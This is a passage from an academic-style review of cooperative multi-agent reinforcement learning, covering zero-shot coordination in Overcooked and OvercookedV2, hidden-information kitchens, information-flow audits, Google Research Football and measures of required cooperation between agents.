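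Even so, the experiment does not show that state coverage also explains the remaining quarter. Gessler and colleagues note that when both agents can see everything, they fail to coordinate only if they choose plans that are immediately incompatible. Two cooks who meet head-on in a narrow loop can do this, since both may push forward or both may back away. Coordination Ring, where going clockwise or anticlockwise is equally good, has the largest remaining gap, as one would expect if some pairs still disagreed about the direction.

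State augmentation also raised self-play scores in Coordination Ring. About half the agents stayed near the old self-play level, but others found faster strategies worth around 300 points. Ordinary training had evidently stopped short of the best play, so some of the 102-point rise in cross-play may come from greater skill. The gap between self-play and cross-play fell by only 47 points because self-play rose by 55. Forced Coordination provides the best evidence that greater skill does not explain all the gains in cross-play, because self-play there barely changed, from 199 to 200, while cross-play rose from 138 to 193.

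A more awkward problem is that the added states came from games between the same agents being tested. An agent about to meet a real stranger has no states from games with that stranger. Gessler and colleagues can fairly answer that they were looking for the cause of the gap, not proposing a practical training method. They add that the agents could not form shared conventions because they never trained together. This claim is slightly too strong, because all ten agents drew from the same store. If most of its games ran clockwise, all ten may have drifted towards going clockwise. Filling the store with games between ten other agents would have been a cleaner test.

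Results from *OvercookedV2* make this worry less serious. The same procedure left large gaps in most of its new kitchens, where one cook has information the other lacks. A shared store of starting states is evidently not enough, in general, to give agents the same conventions.

Finally, none of the partners were human. Gessler and colleagues regard cross-play as a cheap substitute for tests with people, reasoning that agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are unlikely to work with anyone else. But agents that work well together may still fail with people. In an appendix, they accept that partners with varied skills and strategies pose a greater challenge, and that Overcooked has been a challenging test of that kind of teamwork. Their conclusion therefore concerns only zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, where partners have never played together but were trained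 by the same method.

### How large the gap is to begin with

Agents with a near-zero gap between self-play and cross-play scores may still be no better than others at adapting to a partner who uses a different strategy. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues warn in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) that cross-play scores can be high because every training run happened to learn the same strategy, such as always going clockwise.

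The starting gap also varies between research teams. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues also used PPO to train ten ordinary self-play agents in each kitchen. They found a gap of 66 points in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues had found a gap of 2. Their gaps in other kitchens were 126 points in Counter Circuit, 190 in Forced Coordination and 246 in Coordination Ring. Agents that had not trained together averaged 10 points in Forced Coordination, or one soup every two episodes.

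Weak training cannot easily explain these larger gaps. In three of these four kitchens, the self-play scores were within 6 points of those that Gessler and colleagues reported, and in Coordination Ring they were 73 points higher. The two teams' agents must have differed in how readily they adapted to unfamiliar partners, which apparently depends on details of the network and the training as well as on the kitchen. Kang and colleagues did not repeat the state-augmentation experiment, so it is unclear how much state augmentation would have narrowed these gaps.

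They also tested their own remedy. During training, some partners lose points for coming close to a chosen state, so they learn to take detours, and the main agent learns to cook with them. In Coordination Ring, agents trained this way scored 333 in self-play and 316 with strangers, so a 71-point gap is avoidable in that kitchen. But the result doesn't show what caused the gap, because partners who take detours introduce both unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar habits.

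### Unit tests and human-like partners

Four years before *OvercookedV2*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tried something close to state augmentation with partners modelled on people. Their agents trained with simulated humans, and in some runs each episode started from a moment in a recorded game between two people. The researchers expected these starting points to help because an agent that has found one good way to score has no reason to explore the rest of the kitchen.

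They measured the agents' average score with 20 simulated humans that the agents had not trained with. Ten were imitation models, and ten were hand-written planners with human weaknesses, such as pausing to think and looking only a few tasks ahead. They also measured performance on a set of unit tests. In software engineering, a unit test is a small check with a known right answer, used to catch failures that rarely occur in normal use.

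Each unit test put the agent in a situation with an obviously correct response. In one, the agent had to pick up a finished soup from a counter and deliver it. In another, it was blocking a partner and had to move out of the way. Some tests required memory. For example, the agent had to notice that a partner was standing still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and take over. The researchers used four new kitchens and varied details such as where the players and objects started, because a trained agent's behaviour can depend on details that should not matter.

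None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-written planner passed 86% of the tests about unusual kitchens and 95% of those that concerned a partner's behaviour but did not require memory, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. The planner also passed 75% of the memory tests, despite having practically no memory. The imitation models, which often stand in for people in Overcooked experiments, passed only 21% of the tests about unusual kitchens.

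Starting training from states in human games generally improved the unit-test scores for unusual kitchens and unusual partners. But the agent's average score with simulated humans stayed the same when it had trained with imitation models and fell when it had trained with planners. Without the unit tests, the researchers would have concluded that varied starting states were useless or harmful.

These results support Gessler and colleagues' view that ordinary training leaves agents helpless in many situations and that varied starting states reduce the problem. They also show that better state coverage need not lead to higher scores. In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, the extra states came from the same pairings that later produced the scores, whereas in the earlier experiment they came from games between two people. Knott and colleagues had foreseen that a person playing with an agent might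 get into quite different situations, in which case the agent would be practising for the wrong ones. Neither experiment tested whether state augmentation improves scores with real people.

### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent to work in any layout, and Knott and colleagues also called for varied layouts. An agent that rarely sees the same kitchen twice cannot rely on a memorised route, so it might learn more general behaviour, such as fetching whatever the pot still needs and keeping clear of the other cook.

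Jha and colleagues first tried this idea in a small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they occupy different target squares. On a fixed grid, one self-play run may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. Agents from different runs then tend to collide or choose the same target. The researchers trained other agents in self-play with random starting positions and targets, leaving out the fixed grid. When paired on that grid with partners they had not trained with, these agents scored 0.931, where perfect play would earn 0.955.

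This game had two competing conventions, and varied practice largely removed the problem even though the agents met no new partners. A rule such as "red goes up" is useless when the targets lie side by side. A rule that works on most grids, such as heading for the nearer target, is more likely to emerge in every training run. Varied practice can therefore reduce clashes between conventions as well as improve state coverage. So if a gap closes after varied practice, poor state coverage was not necessarily the only cause.

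For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, places the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random, sometimes adds extra ones, and rotates the result. It also ensures that the players can reach everything they need. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers kept the five original kitchens out of training and tested the agents on them and on 100 newly generated ones. They trained six agents with each method for 3 billion steps, so agents that practised in many kitchens had no advantage in computing time.

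They compared their agents, which were trained across many layouts, with several kinds trained in one kitchen at a time. These included fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with self-play agents saved at different stages of their training, and E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict the partner's moves. Averaged over the original kitchens, the many-layout agents scored higher in cross-play than all the single-kitchen agents, even though only the single-kitchen agents had trained there. In the 100 new kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero. Further training in a single kitchen raised the many-layout agents' scores in that kitchen but lowered them in new ones.

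Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, 40 each for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Teams with a many-kitchen agent scored significantly more than teams with a fictitious co-play agent but less than teams with an E3T agent. People nevertheless rated the many-kitchen agents as the most adaptable and least frustrating partners, and collided with them less than with any other kind of agent. The researchers suggest that these agents gave way to people even when this slowed the cooking.

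*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) used a harder test and reported much worse results. Agents trained for about 400 million steps in kitchens that did not use the original wall plans. The study compared four methods of producing these kitchens, ranging from random placement to a second learning program that designs kitchens to suit the agent's current ability. The agents were then tested in the five original kitchens and 32 others, many of them mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of one another.

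Agents trained with the learned designer did best, but they averaged 13 points in self-play in the original kitchens and served two or more soups in 14.6% of episodes. The other three methods averaged between 0.6 and 4 points. An agent with the same kind of network averaged 217 points when it trained directly in those five kitchens, so the network could learn all five. One likely reason for the low scores is that about a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to cook in, and many others required long, inefficient routes.

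The two teams agree that training in a single kitchen does not prepare an agent for others, but they disagree about how much training in many kitchens helps. Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that Jha and colleagues generated their training kitchens from the layouts they later used as tests, so the agents already knew the walls of the test kitchens, though not the exact kitchens. In what they call a preliminary analysis, Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained those agents and tested them in their own 32 kitchens. The average score was 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 episodes. Jha and colleagues criticise the earlier version of the challenge for including impossible kitchens.

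Differences in the training kitchens and the amount of training probably explain much of the disagreement. The results also bear on different questions. The agents in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* could hardly cook in the test kitchens even with copies of themselves, so their low scores with strangers reflect a lack of skill and provide little evidence about conventions. The positive results show that an agent can learn to work with strangers in rearranged versions of familiar kitchens, but not that it can do so in any kitchen.

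Kang and colleagues provide some outside evidence on the positive results. They tested the many-kitchen method and ordinary self-play, with ten training runs of each.

| Layout | One kitchen: self-play | One kitchen: cross-play | Share | Many kitchens: self-play | Many kitchens: cross-play | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 74% | 221 | 219 | 99% |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 14% | 203 | 175 | 86% |
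| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 5% | 112 | 81 | 72% |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 20% | 82 | 52 | 63% |

Agents that had not trained together scored more in all four kitchens when they had practiced in many kitchens instead of one, and they kept a far larger share of their self-play score. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the many-kitchen agents trained for 3 billion steps and the single-kitchen agents for 30 million. Still, as in the state-augmentation experiment, more varied practice closed much of the gap between self-play and play with strangers without any new training partners. Unlike in that experiment, it also came with lower self-play scores, which in Counter Circuit were about half those of the single-kitchen agents.

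### Conventions that remain

Agents can still have conflicting habits after practice in thousands of kitchens, so poor state coverage is not the whole explanation. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* looked for such habits in eight self-play agents trained across generated kitchens. In Coordination Ring, when the agents stood in the bottom left corner, facing up and holding an onion, some preferred to go up (clockwise) and others preferred to go right (anticlockwise). In Counter Circuit, when the agents held an onion just below the right-hand pot, some used that pot and others walked on to the left.

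The study also measured how much the eight agents' choices differed overall, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike. These many-kitchen agents scored 0.245 in Coordination Ring and 0.334 in Counter Circuit, compared with 0.384 and 0.377 for agents trained only in the kitchen being tested. Varied practice thus seems to make conventions more alike, but not identical. In Asymmetric Advantages, however, the many-kitchen agents differed more than the single-kitchen agents.

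The clash was more serious in a simple foraging game, where two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Agents trained with many goal positions did well in new positions with a familiar partner, but their scores dropped with a new partner. Unlike in the game with two target squares, varied training did not lead separate runs to compatible choices.

The researchers then used the remaining disagreements for training. They took six of the many-kitchen agents, added copies saved early, midway and late in training, and taught a new agent to cook with all of them across many kitchens. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the 73 human participants scored significantly more with this agent than with any of the five alternatives, including an agent trained in many kitchens by self-play alone. This suggests that training with varied partners adds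 a benefit beyond that of training in varied kitchens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners, though, because the new agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, and its cross-play scores fell clearly without this prediction.

Agents can also have rigid habits about who does which job. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with four simple partners, two that only prepared soup and two that only served it. An agent trained by ordinary self-play put no onions in a pot with any of them. With the two serving partners it did almost nothing, so the team had no soup to serve. With a partner that filled the pot but never started it, the agent picked up about 22 dishes per episode and served no soup. An agent trained with the study's method added about five onions per episode when its partner only served. The self-play agent's behaviour looks like a convention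 about the division of labour, but the agent may also never have seen an empty pot that its partner was not about to fill.

The number of possible conventions also depends on the version of the game. Gessler and colleagues say that most of the original kitchens have straightforward solutions with few alternatives. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) used a version in which cooks choose whole tasks, such as fetching or chopping a tomato, instead of single steps. Many joint plans earn similar scores in this version, and small differences in what a partner can do lead to quite different behaviour. The study describes coordination in this version as sensitive to conventions, even though cooks must do some tasks in a fixed order, such as chopping vegetables before plating them.

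## Hidden information, memory and communication

In the original Overcooked kitchens, agents form conventions about where to walk and who does which job. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has information about it that the other lacks. In a real restaurant, the waiter knows what a customer ordered and the cook has to find out. Whether a game can test this kind of teamwork depends on what information it hides and from which players.

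### When hidden information matters

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, point out that a team that observes nothing can play some games with hidden information perfectly. If a game always starts from the same position and involves no chance, some sequence of joint actions earns the most reward, and each player can replay its part by counting steps. A policy that uses only the step number and the player's identity is called open-loop, while a closed-loop policy responds to what the player observes. Narrowing the players' view in such a game therefore does not lower the best possible score.

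Researchers had been using the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge to test teamwork under partial observability. Ellis and colleagues trained ordinary agents and open-loop agents on it. The open-loop agents knew only the time step and which unit they controlled, so they had to rely on memorised moves. They still won as often as the ordinary agents on several maps, and failed completely on only four.

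Randomness requires agents to observe what is happening, but it does not require them to rely on each other's knowledge. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that affects what another agent should do, and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observations. Hiding an empty corner of the kitchen from a cook doesn't meet this definition, because the corner doesn't affect what the cook should do. A fact that no cook can discover doesn't meet it either, because nobody can pass it on.

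The original Overcooked has no meaningful partial observability. It also has no chance events, and the cooks start in fixed places, so two cooks could play optimally by each memorising a sequence of 400 moves. This would work only if both kept to their sequences, which is one reason unfamiliar partners make the game much harder.

A high score in these kitchens therefore cannot show whether an agent can pass on a fact, ask for one, or remember something it can no longer see. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the challenge in the original game as mainly coordinating and dividing up subtasks, not gathering information. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that each of the five kitchens has a single fixed recipe, so a cook's uncertainty about its partner is purely spatial.

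In the original game, an agent can see the whole kitchen, but its partner's policy stays hidden. The agent can see where an unfamiliar partner is standing but not what that partner will do next, so memory can help. This is why some of Knott and colleagues' unit tests required memory.

### A recipe that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to make cooks depend on each other's knowledge. They limited each cook's view, randomised the starting positions and added a recipe that changes during play. In their experiments, a cook sees two squares in every direction.

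The limited view made little difference by itself. When Gessler and colleagues applied it to the five original kitchens, with random starts, their agents scored about as well as earlier agents that could see everything, or better. The comparison isn't exact because they had also improved the neural network. But most of these kitchens are small, with both cooks in one room, so a cook can soon find out what it needs to know by walking around.

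The hidden recipe matters more. In the new kitchens, the game picks one of two soups at random, each made from three units of a single ingredient. A panel on the wall shows the recipe to any cook close enough to see it. Serving the right soup earns 20 points and makes the game pick again at random, while serving the wrong one loses 20. The penalty stops a cook with access to all the ingredients from doing well by ignoring its partner and serving the two soups in turn, because that strategy then earns zero on average.

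The cooks still cannot talk. They can signal by leaving things on counters or moving in a particular way within the partner's view, but the pair has to learn what these signals mean. Some kitchens also have a button that shows the recipe to the other cook but carries a penalty. In the re-implementation that CoGrid's *Overcooked V2* describes, pressing the button deducts 5 points and the recipe stays visible for 10 steps.

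### One episode in each kind of kitchen

The new kitchens come in three kinds, each with a simpler and a harder version. CoGrid's maps of the simpler versions show how an episode might go.

In Grounded coordination, a wall of counters divides the kitchen. The cook on the left can see the recipe panel but can pick up only broccoli, which belongs in neither soup. The cook on the right has the onions, tomatoes, plates, pot and serving area. Suppose the recipe is tomato soup. The left cook presses a button in the dividing wall to show the recipe to the right cook, who puts three tomatoes in the pot, waits 20 steps and serves the soup. The pair earns 20 points minus 5 for the button, and the game sets the next recipe.

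A pair that has trained together can avoid the penalty by using a private code. The left cook might put broccoli on the dividing counter to mean "tomato" and leave the counter empty to mean "onion". The pair then earns the full 20 points, but a cook who trained separately wouldn't understand the code. The pair faces the same choice as in the Cat-Dog game, except that each message takes many steps to send and act on.

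**Test-time protocol formation.** The kitchen is the same, but an ordinary counter replaces the button, and the game signals when a delivery is correct. No code learned in advance is sure to work, so the pair has to settle on one during the episode. Suppose the left cook puts broccoli on the upper counter for onion soup and on the lower counter for tomato soup. If the right cook is a stranger, it has to guess what the first placement means. Whichever soup it serves, it can work out from the result what both positions mean, though a wrong delivery loses the pair 20 points. Every later order should then go right, provided that the left cook keeps to its code and the right cook remembers the result.

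**Demo cook** has neither a button nor a delivery signal. The first cook can see the recipe and has onions and tomatoes at the far end of a long room. The second cook is on the other side of the pot, with the plates and the serving area. If the recipe is tomato soup, the first cook fetches a tomato and drops it into the pot. Each soup has only one ingredient, so the second cook can tell from that tomato what to make. The pair needs no code, because adding the first ingredient also reveals the recipe. Agents that train together may still invent one, perhaps using the broccoli dispenser near the pot to save the first cook a long walk.

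### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Gessler and colleagues compared four training methods. Researchers had already used three of them in the old kitchens: self-play, state augmentation and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with saved self-play agents.

The fourth method, other-play, is meant to stop agents from relying on arbitrary codes. Hu and colleagues proposed it in 2020. It requires a list of the game's symmetries, meaning changes of labels that leave the task the same, such as swapping the two soup ingredients throughout. During training, the method applies a random symmetry φ to one partner's policy and maximises

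E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where E is the average over the symmetries. In OvercookedV2, the researchers achieve this by randomly swapping onions and tomatoes, or not, in what each cook observes. The swap lasts for a whole episode, and the two cooks may have different swaps.

Suppose the left cook sees "onion" on the panel when the recipe is tomato, while the right cook sees everything correctly. If they use a fixed code in which broccoli means "onion", the right cook makes the wrong soup. Across many episodes, the code fails as often as it works, so training gives the cooks no reason to keep it. The button still works because it shows the right cook the recipe with the same labels as the ingredients that cook can see. Dropping a real tomato into the pot also works.

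Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each method in each kitchen and tested every pairing for 500 episodes. Each cell below gives the average score with the original partner, followed by the average with strangers.

| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
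| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

In the simple grounded kitchen, self-play agents scored 154 points with their own partners but −55 with strangers, which is worse than the 0 that two cooks would have scored by standing still all episode. In recordings, Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents signalling with ingredients on the middle counter. Strangers misread these signals, and some pairs stopped working altogether while others kept serving the wrong soup.

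A score of 154 is nearly eight correct soups. If a pair cooked at the same pace but lost 5 points for pressing the button before each soup, it would score roughly 115. An agent could do this with any partner that understood the display, whereas the best average with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen was 46.

State augmentation helped most in the simple demo kitchen, where it raised the score with strangers from 36 to 112. This fits the explanation for why it worked in the old kitchens. A tomato in the pot means the same thing whoever put it there, so a cook mainly needs practice noticing it at unexpected moments. In the grounded and test-time kitchens, strangers still scored below zero on average after state augmentation, as one would expect if their signals conflicted.

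Other-play brought the worst scores up to around zero, the same score cooks would earn by serving nothing or by guessing. It didn't remove private habits, since other-play agents in the simple test-time kitchen still earned 121 points with their own partners but −3 with strangers. This is possibly because the researchers swapped only the ingredients, so a pair could still develop its own habits about where and when to signal. They note that other-play requires knowing the symmetries in advance, and that these differ from kitchen to kitchen.

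Fictitious co-play had the smallest gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in all six kitchens, mostly because its agents did badly with everyone. In the simple demo kitchen, they scored 22 with familiar partners and 1 with unfamiliar ones. However, they had the best scores with unfamiliar partners in the four grounded and test-time kitchens. The researchers trained each fictitious co-play agent with only eight self-play agents and suggest that more might have helped.

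A stronger method might solve some of these kitchens. Off-belief learning is intended to make agents interpret actions without assuming a shared code. Gessler and colleagues did not test it, but they expected it to learn to use the button and to struggle in the test-time kitchens, where no signal has a meaning of its own. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) combines other-play with information about what the partner is attending to, but the only OvercookedV2 kitchen it covers is the simple demo kitchen.

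Researchers can also hide a partner's choice instead of a fact about the game. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* uses a version of Counter Circuit with onions and tomatoes, and three recipes that each need both. The cooks can't see each other when they are on opposite sides of the central counter. Each has to use the contents of the pot and the other's choice of dispenser to work out which soup the other is making.

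### An audit of what trained teams use

Agents trained in a game with hidden information may still not use memory or each other's knowledge. Tessera and colleagues investigated what agents actually use in 37 scenarios, including the five original Overcooked kitchens and 11 from OvercookedV2. These 11 are the six new kitchens and limited-view versions of the original five.

Several of their measures rely on mutual information. The entropy H(X) measures how unpredictable X is. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces that unpredictability. I(X; Y | Z) is the reduction for someone who already knows Z. Let *o* be a cook's current observation, *h* its earlier observations and actions, and *a* its current action, with subscripts for cooks *i* and *j*. The audit asks four questions:

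- **Does memory raise the score?** The memory gap is J(π with memory) − J(π without memory). It compares a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, with a feed-forward network, which responds only to the current observation. A scenario counts if the gain is statistically significant and the past also helps predict the agent's actions, as measured by I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ).
- **Does one cook's private information help predict the other's action?** Private information flow is I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ), or what cook *i*'s history and view add to cook *j*'s own.
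- **Are simultaneous actions linked?** Synchronous coupling is I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ). It is high if, for example, one cook tends to step left exactly when the other steps right, for no reason that either can currently see.
- **Does one cook's past influence the other's next action?** Directed influence is the average over all steps of I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ). It leaves out current observations, so it can pick up cases where one cook puts down an onion and the other then sees it and picks it up.

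Tessera and colleagues divide each information measure by the uncertainty it could have removed, which gives a number from 0 to 1. They then shuffle the order of each agent's actions within an episode and recalculate the measure. They count a property as present if the real value is higher than the average shuffled value for at least one agent under at least one training method.

| Property | Original kitchens | OvercookedV2 kitchens |
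|---|---|---|
| Memory raises the score | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 |
| Private information flow | 1 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| Synchronous coupling | 5 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| Directed influence | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 |

Tessera and colleagues take the rise in private information flow as confirmation that OvercookedV2 works as its designers intended. OvercookedV2 has only six new kitchens, so at least three of the nine that passed this test must be old ones. Apparently, limiting the agents' view is enough for a kitchen to pass.

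These counts are little guide to the size of the effects. Synchronous coupling was present in every original kitchen, but it never exceeded 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. The low count for directed influence in the original game is also ambiguous, because when a cook sees the whole kitchen, its own history already includes nearly everything its partner did. The partner's history can then add little, even if the two constantly respond to each other.

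A more basic problem with private information flow is that its exact value should be zero in every kitchen. Each agent chooses its actions from its own observations and memory, so once these are known, knowing what its partner has seen does not help predict its next action. Estimates can still be positive because the researchers use a short window or the network's internal state in place of the full history, and because they have limited data.

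The audit's figures suggest that such errors matter. A feed-forward network cannot use the past, so the estimate of how much the past adds to the current view should be zero. In the original kitchens, the estimates for these networks are between 0.10 and 0.17. Comparing them with estimates from shuffled actions does not remove this error, because shuffling also breaks the link between an action and what the agent currently sees.

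The rise from one kitchen in five to nine in eleven may still reflect a real change. The cooks in OvercookedV2 see different parts of the kitchen, so one cook's view can fill gaps in an incomplete record of what the other sees. But the rise is weaker evidence that one cook told the other anything.

### Why memory brought no gain

Memory didn't help in any of the 11 OvercookedV2 kitchens, and in nine of them the median difference favoured the networks without memory. This seems odd, since Gessler and colleagues had added a recurrent layer to their own network because they thought agents would need to remember the recipe.

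One explanation is that the kitchen can store the information. Broccoli left on a counter stays there until someone moves it, and a tomato in the pot shows which soup to make for as long as it is visible. A cook that can check these signs when needed has little to remember. Hidden information can therefore affect what the cooks do even if each responds only to what it currently sees.

Another explanation is that the recurrent networks were poorly trained. They scored 220 points less than the feed-forward networks in the original Asymmetric Advantages kitchen and 61 points less in the simple demo kitchen. A network could learn to ignore its memory, so a deficit as large as 220 points must come from the training. Tessera and colleagues also found no significant gain from memory in the card game Hanabi, a standard test of reasoning with hidden information. They attribute this to the training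 methods' failure to make good use of memory.

They therefore warn that their measures describe the policies these methods produced, and that stronger or weaker methods could give different results in the same game. A memory gap of zero means only that this recurrent network did no better than this feed-forward one, so the best possible team might still benefit from memory.

The audit also tested agents with their training partners, with whom they already shared a code. An agent paired with a stranger has to learn what a signal means from the result of a delivery and use that knowledge for the next order. A feed-forward network, which has no memory, could do this only if the kitchen kept a record of the result. Memory may therefore be most useful with unfamiliar partners, but the audit did not test that case.

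### What football players can see

Tessera and colleagues did not include Google Research Football in their audit. Unlike either version of Overcooked, the game combines a lot of chance with little private information for players.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, explain that the game's randomness affects passes as well as shots, so a memorised attack is likely to go wrong as soon as a pass lands somewhere unexpected. Ellis and colleagues ran their open-loop test on StarCraft, so it doesn't show how far memorised moves would get in a short football drill with the usual randomness.

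Each player's raw observation includes the ball and every player on the pitch, so a winger doesn't need to tell a teammate where the goalkeeper is. Song and colleagues say that players can observe nearly everything, and suggest limiting their vision in future work to make the game more realistic. Ellis and colleagues say that football's fully observable states make coordination easier. The information still hidden from a player is mostly what the other players are about to do.

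Song and colleagues compared agents trained separately with PPO against the Multi-Agent Transformer, a single network that receives every player's observations and chooses the team's actions one after another. In the drill with three attackers, the single network won 88.5% of the time and the separate agents 91.7%, so pooling the players' observations brought no advantage. In the corner drill, which involves the whole team, the single network won 71% of the time and the separate agents 50%. Shared observations are unlikely to explain this difference if every player could already see the pitch. Song and colleagues suggest that the network is better at learning how the players relate to one another. It may also help that the network bases each player's action partly on those it has already chosen for others.

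Descriptions of Google Research Football conflict, partly because researchers give their agents different observations. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses full matches in which all players share information about the whole game. *HYGMA* (2025) calls the drill with three attackers partially observable and gives its agents the relative positions of nearby players. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses local information, measured relative to each player, in two small drills. Important information is lost when distant players are left out, but not when positions are simply measured from the player instead of the centre of the pitch. In a drill with only a few players near the goal, even leaving out distant players may not hide much.

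In *HiComm* (2026), a study of learned communication, the three attackers may have little information to share. Each receives 103 numbers, which include the position and movement of the ball and the opponents. For comparison, the study also gives each attacker all three sets of observations, or 309 numbers, but much of this longer list must describe the same scene from a different player's position. If messages improve the score in such a drill, they may be helping players agree on a plan or process what they can already see, rather than giving them new information about the pitch.

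*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) hides everything outside a player's visual range, as Song and colleagues proposed. Under this restriction, two earlier communication methods, MAGIC and TarMAC, scored far below their previously published results. The study's own method, which trains agents to make predictions as well as to play, learned faster and scored more often. The drop suggests that success on the usual, almost fully visible pitch is poor evidence that a communication method can make up for what players cannot see, although the comparison with published scores was not controlled and other details may have changed too. Testing each method with and without messages on both the normal and restricted pitches would separate the value of sharing facts from the value of agreeing on a plan.

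## Whether teammates rely on each other

Cooks in Overcooked who can see the whole kitchen have little information to share, but they may still depend on each other's work. One cook can leave onions on a counter for the other to use, or each can make whole soups alone, and the team's score doesn't show which happened.

### Required and optional cooperation

In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) define a problem as requiring cooperation if the agents can reach a given goal together but none of them can reach it alone. If one agent is enough, extra agents only make the work more efficient, and cooperation is optional.

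If the goal is to serve a soup, only one of the five original kitchens requires cooperation.

| Layout | Can one cook serve a soup alone? | How a second cook can help |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Yes | Fetch ingredients or a dish while the first is busy |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Yes, on either side | Take the job that is quicker from that side |
| Coordination Ring | Yes | Share the carrying and go the same way round |
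| Forced Coordination | No | Supply onions and dishes, or cook and serve |
| Counter Circuit | Yes | Pass onions across the central counter |

The cooks in Forced Coordination have the same skills but can reach different places. Zhang and Kambhampati give the similar example of delivery trucks that cannot leave their own cities. A "super agent" with the combined reach of all the trucks could make the deliveries alone. Likewise, a cook who could get to both sides of the counter could do the cooking alone.

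A more demanding goal can make cooperation necessary in other kitchens too. Zhang and Kambhampati's basic analysis leaves out time, and they note that including it can only make required cooperation more common. One cook can serve a soup in Counter Circuit, but perhaps not eight soups in 400 steps. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), agents have to pass onions over the counter there to get a perfect score. In Asymmetric Advantages, either cook can make soup alone, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses the same layout as one where high performance requires collaboration. These descriptions are compatible because a cook who can make soup alone may still need help to make a lot of it.

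### Why learners settle for working side by side

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) argue that when cooperation is optional, agents often learn to work separately because they rarely try joint strategies during training. They attribute this to shadowed equilibria, a known problem in which a good joint strategy looks bad to a learner whose partner has not yet learned its part.

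Suppose that carrying an onion to the pot is worth 6 points to the team, whatever the partner does. Passing it, by leaving it on the central counter, is worth 10 if the partner picks it up and 0 otherwise. Passing is better only if the partner picks up more than 60% of the onions. A partner that is still acting almost at random might pick up one in ten, so passing earns 1 point on average and both cooks learn to carry. After that, onions seldom appear on the counter, and neither cook gets much practice at collecting them. A cook who starts passing will lose the team points unless the other cook also changes, so the pair is stuck at a Nash equilibrium that earns less than passing and collecting would.

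The extra rewards that Carroll and colleagues used in training do little to correct this, because agents don't earn any of them for leaving an onion where a partner can reach it.

Rare handovers alone do not cause the problem. Agents acting at random also seldom pass anything useful in Forced Coordination, which makes that kitchen hard to learn. Ordinary self-play agents still learn it and reach about 200 points, because passing is the only way to score. In Counter Circuit, a learner that never discovers passing can still score fairly well.

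### Counting useful handovers

Biswas and colleagues measure how much teammates rely on each other by counting what they call constructive interdependencies. They first translate a recorded game into STRIPS, a language for planning problems. Each action in STRIPS has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can happen) and effects (facts that it makes true or false).

Two actions are interdependent if one player's action makes true a fact that the other player's later action needs. In symbols, player *j* acts at time *t*, player *i* acts *k* steps later, and

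add(aⱼᵗ) ⊆ pre(aᵢᵗ⁺ᵏ)

where "add" means the facts an action makes true and "pre" means its preconditions. Player *j* is the giver and player *i* is the receiver. The pair of actions is constructive if it meets two further conditions:

- **Goal-reaching:** the object involved ends up as part of the goal, as an onion does when someone serves the soup it is in.
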